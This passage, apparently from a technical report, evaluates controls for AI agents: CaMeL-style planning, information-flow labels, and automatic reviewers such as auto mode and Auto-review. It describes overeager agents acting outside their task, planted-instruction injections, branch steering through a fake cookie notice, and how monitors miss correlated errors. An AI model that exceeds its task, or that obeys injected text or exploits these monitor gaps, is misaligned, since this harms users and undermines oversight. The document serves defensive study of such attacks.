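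One finding does show a control causing failures. In 26 of 58 runs by one system in the wider collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, which ended that agent's work. In 25 of those runs, the test software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The questions were ordinary, so most of the rejections were presumably mistakes.

### Separating instructions from data

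The separation that ranked last in that comparison is meant to defend against prompt injection, and it does far better at that. The best-known design, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads.

The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. It never sees an email, a web page or any other outside content. The reading model handles that content but cannot call tools. An interpreter, a program that carries out the plan step by step, makes the actual tool calls. For a refund, the plan might look like this:

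```
complaint = read_email("latest complaint")
order     = reading_model("find the order number", complaint)
refund(order, 30)
```

Suppose the complaint contains the planted instruction "refund every customer". The reading model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong value for the order number and cannot add a step to the program.

A wrong order number could still send 30 pounds to an attacker. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against policies and allows or denies the call. A policy could refuse any refund whose order number came from an email. CaMeL thus combines a process control, the fixed plan, with a check at the output stage.

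None of this would have caught the shop's 400 refunds, because the trusted planning model would write the faulty query itself. A fixed plan might make such a mistake harder to catch, because the 400 names returned by the query would never go back to the planning model. The plan would need to specify in advance what to do if the list was too long.

### The cost in completed tasks

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task completion vary widely. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in the AgentDojo tests while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger reduction on the same tests. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, completed 59, though at least 20 attacks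 succeeded against it. The developers of a competing system ran this comparison, and they had to adapt both CaMeL and Progent to do so.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's policies cause much of the drop in completed tasks. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies off, it completed 32 of 48 ordinary runs with one model and 34 with the other, compared with 18 for each model with the policies on. Many tasks require an action based on outside data, such as paying a bill described in a file, and the policies forbid that.

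In return, the policies stopped a small number of attacks. Attacks succeeded in five of 622 runs without the policies and in none of 588 runs with them. The fixed plan already stopped the rest, partly because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack required a tool that a plan for the user's task would not normally include. For example, an attack that needs to make a payment fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions.

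The fixed plan also causes some tasks to fail. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after the agent had seen a result. In some runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program continued because the plan did not allow for this substitution.

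Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking need far longer plans, because the plans must account for whether a window is open or a notice covers the page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in AgentDojo. Their adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

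Tracking where data came from becomes more restrictive as a task gets longer. Once an agent has read something secret, a cautious system treats everything the agent produces afterwards as secret and may block harmless actions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model. Five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which involved secrets. The share of calls affected by the secret label was about five percentage points higher when all messages passed through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly. Dividing the work among more agents also limited the spread but created more connections to monitor. No layout prevented label creep, so somebody must be able to remove labels that no longer apply.

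### Attacks that a fixed plan does not stop

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that can remove labels in a controlled way. While writing the plan, before it reads anything from outside, the planning model may mark specific outside data as acceptable for a specific use. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary runs with its checks always on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

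In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent did what the user requested, with the tool the user expected. Preventing Randori from marking data as acceptable blocked this attack, but it also reduced the number of ordinary runs completed from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Garby and colleagues note that other systems of this kind fail on the same type of case. The only other remedy is for a person or program to read the bill and recognize it as suspicious.

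An attacker can also choose which of a plan's existing steps the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. Their agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

CaMeL's tracking also has a gap. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes", changes it to "no" only if the customer's bank balance is low, and sends an email if the variable is still "yes". When the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so CaMeL does not mark it as depending on the secret balance and allows the email, even though the email reveals that the balance is high. A ban on such leaks is one of the policies that a monitor cannot fully check from a single run.

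Connecting several protected agents creates another vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three connected agents, all running CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the coordinating agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator pasted text from the database into its request to the agent that handled messages. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model took the planted text as part of a trusted request, and the agent also emailed the data to the attacker.

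The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and prevents outside text from entering the instruction channel. Across five models with 949 attacked tasks each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, moving from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL lowered the task success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

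### An injection test of two products

Input and output checks leave the agent free to change its plan, so they prevent fewer tasks from being completed but provide no guarantee. *MAS-Guard* (2026) compares two kinds of check inside one system. Attacks in Agent Security Bench succeeded 15.0% of the time with checks on each agent's inputs, tool calls and results, and 36.6% of the time with checks only on whether the agents were keeping to their tasks and roles. In one case, a retrieved document contained an instruction to solve an unrelated mathematics exercise and put the result in the answer, and the first kind of check blocked the document before it reached the agent. Checks close to where the attack enters did better in this comparison, but it does not separate the effect of the input checks from that of the output checks.

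Auto mode also combines the two. A reviewer judges proposed actions, and a separate detector scans web pages, files and tool results. If something in them looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the software adds a warning before the agent reads the content.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review in a study that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and mode. A successful attack would have caused harm such as leaked data, fraud or stolen passwords. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which lacked the protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

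| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result is poor evidence that auto mode helped. If the average covers the same three models that Trajectory Labs tested with auto mode, 0.09% corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, another 2,160 attempts would produce no successes by chance about one time in seven. The attempts were also not independent, because each scenario ran ten times. Even with no successes in 72 scenarios, the models could be vulnerable to as many as 4% of similar scenarios.

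For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 137 successes without Auto-review and 42 with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, so the 5.83% may be out of date.

The gap between the two companies is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with Anthropic, but it developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have known about that model's weaknesses when it trained its newer models. Attacks developed against a GPT model might have produced a smaller gap.

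### What an output check adds when the model resists

An injection has to get past the agent before an output check matters:

```
success rate = share of attacks the agent obeys
             × share of those that the check misses
```

If the same attacks misled GPT-5.6 Sol in both modes, Auto-review missed 42 of 137, or 31%. In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review missed between 0.7% and about 10% of injection cases, depending on which harms counted. The Trajectory Labs figure may be higher partly because it includes only attacks that had already misled a capable model. Those attacks may also be more likely to mislead the reviewer, which can see the same hostile text in the tool results. Some harmful browser actions may also never have reached Auto-review.

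Auto-review prevented about 132 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. A check with the same 31% miss rate would prevent fewer than one per 1,000 for the Claude models, because they obeyed so few attacks. An output check can prevent fewer attacks when the model already resists injection well, but it still wrongly blocks actions at the same rate.

The same applies to CaMeL, which separates instructions from data. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of the 949 attacks in their test succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding it there could only reduce the number of tasks the model completed. They warn against concluding that the model is immune. In a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to the models succeeded against every leading model included. A developer might therefore keep a second layer to guard against attacks that nobody has yet tried.

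Agents also cause harm without an attacker, which is the stronger reason to keep an output check for a model that resists planted instructions well. That resistance does not prevent actions the agent decides to take on its own. Anthropic tuned auto mode's reviewer mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes.

### The arithmetic of layers

Developers often combine checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. In practice, the actions that are hard for one check may be hard for the other. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between the misses, the joint miss rate is:

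```
m1·m2 + ρ · √( m1·(1 − m1) · m2·(1 − m2) )

independent (ρ = 0):    0.10 × 0.10                =  1.0%
correlated (ρ = 0.5):   0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.09   =  5.5%
```

The second check misses 10% of dangerous actions overall, but if its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first check, it misses 55% of the actions that the first check missed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing a second check on the actions that the first one missed instead of relying on its average miss rate.

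Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows such a measurement, because each dangerous command went both to a person and to auto mode. The published counts imply this table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands. With a tester as a second check, 110 would still have gone through. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, about 100 would have gone through (116 × 910 / 1,053). Testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

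However, the correlation between the misses was only about 0.09. The extra layer added so little mainly because the testers blocked few commands of any kind. Even if the misses had been independent, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Adding auto mode behind a tester would have helped much more, reducing missed commands from 910 to 110. To improve this combination, a company would gain more from better human review, or from asking reviewers different questions, than from making the two checks less alike.

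Adding checks also increases false blocks, because an action goes ahead only if every check allows it. Two checks that each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions would together block 9.75% of them if their errors were independent, and about 7.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Similar checks therefore interrupt the user less often, but they also catch fewer harmful actions.

Giving each check different evidence can make the checks less likely to miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of deceiving the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted the monitors' votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

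In the shop's case, three validators that read the list of 400 names would probably all approve it, since it matches the refunds. One validator that separately looked up which orders were charged twice would find only 40. Using three different models would not help if they all relied on the same faulty query.

Auto mode's two layers follow this principle because, of the two, only the detector reads outside content. An injection that gets past the detector and misleads the agent cannot reach the reviewer directly. It can still succeed if the resulting action looks like something the user wanted, as with the replaced bill. Anthropic has not published how often both layers miss the same attack.

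### Which stage has evidence for which fault

Research on post-impact controls is mostly about finding out what happened. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) describes a system that examines an agent's records afterwards and traces how outside data influenced its actions, including through memories saved in one session and used in another. In 400 scenarios, it detected this influence substantially better than an existing information-flow system. An investigator could use the results to decide which later actions to reverse, but could not recall any data that had left the company.

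Few studies have directly tested controls against cumulative violations, either. Tallam argues that ordinary authorization software cannot stop them because it checks each request separately. The proposed architecture keeps a record of the session, so that an agent that has read confidential material loses permission to send anything outside. Nobody has yet tested the whole architecture on live agents.

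The table below shows the evidence on six kinds of fault at each of the four stages. A false belief is an error such as the mistaken identity in the Alex Turner case. Harm from permitted actions is damage done by an action that the user's request covers, such as paying the replaced bill. The figures come from different tests, so a lower figure does not show that one control is better than another. A dash means that none of the studies or cases described so far provides evidence.

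| Fault | Input | Process | Output | Post-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | With local checks on inputs and tool calls, 15.0% of attacks succeeded (*MAS-Guard*) | CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (*SecureClaw*) | Auto-review cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83% | Tracing finds which actions the attack influenced (Cai and Wen) |
| Overeager action | No hostile text to find | An agent with broad permissions changed projects outside its task (Salerno and colleagues) | Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases | 11 of 16,118 objections of all kinds involved damage that was hard to reverse (Tang and colleagues) |
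| False belief | 72% of failed runs already contained contrary evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Task contracts would have reached 67% of failed runs | Rules on tool calls would have reached 32%, human review 33% | Gemini CLI's attempted repair failed because of the same false belief |
| Hidden tool behavior | – | – | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode, 7.8% with Caper | – |
| Cumulative violation | – | Session-wide rules, not yet tested on live agents (Tallam) | A monitor caught 86% with a memory of earlier steps, 20% without (Hossain and colleagues) | Knight Capital lost over 400 million dollars selling stock it had bought by accident |
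| Harm from permitted actions | A check would have to recognize the replaced bill as suspicious | The user's plan already includes the payment | Refusing payments based on outside files stopped the attack but cost five or six of 48 runs (Garby and colleagues) | – |
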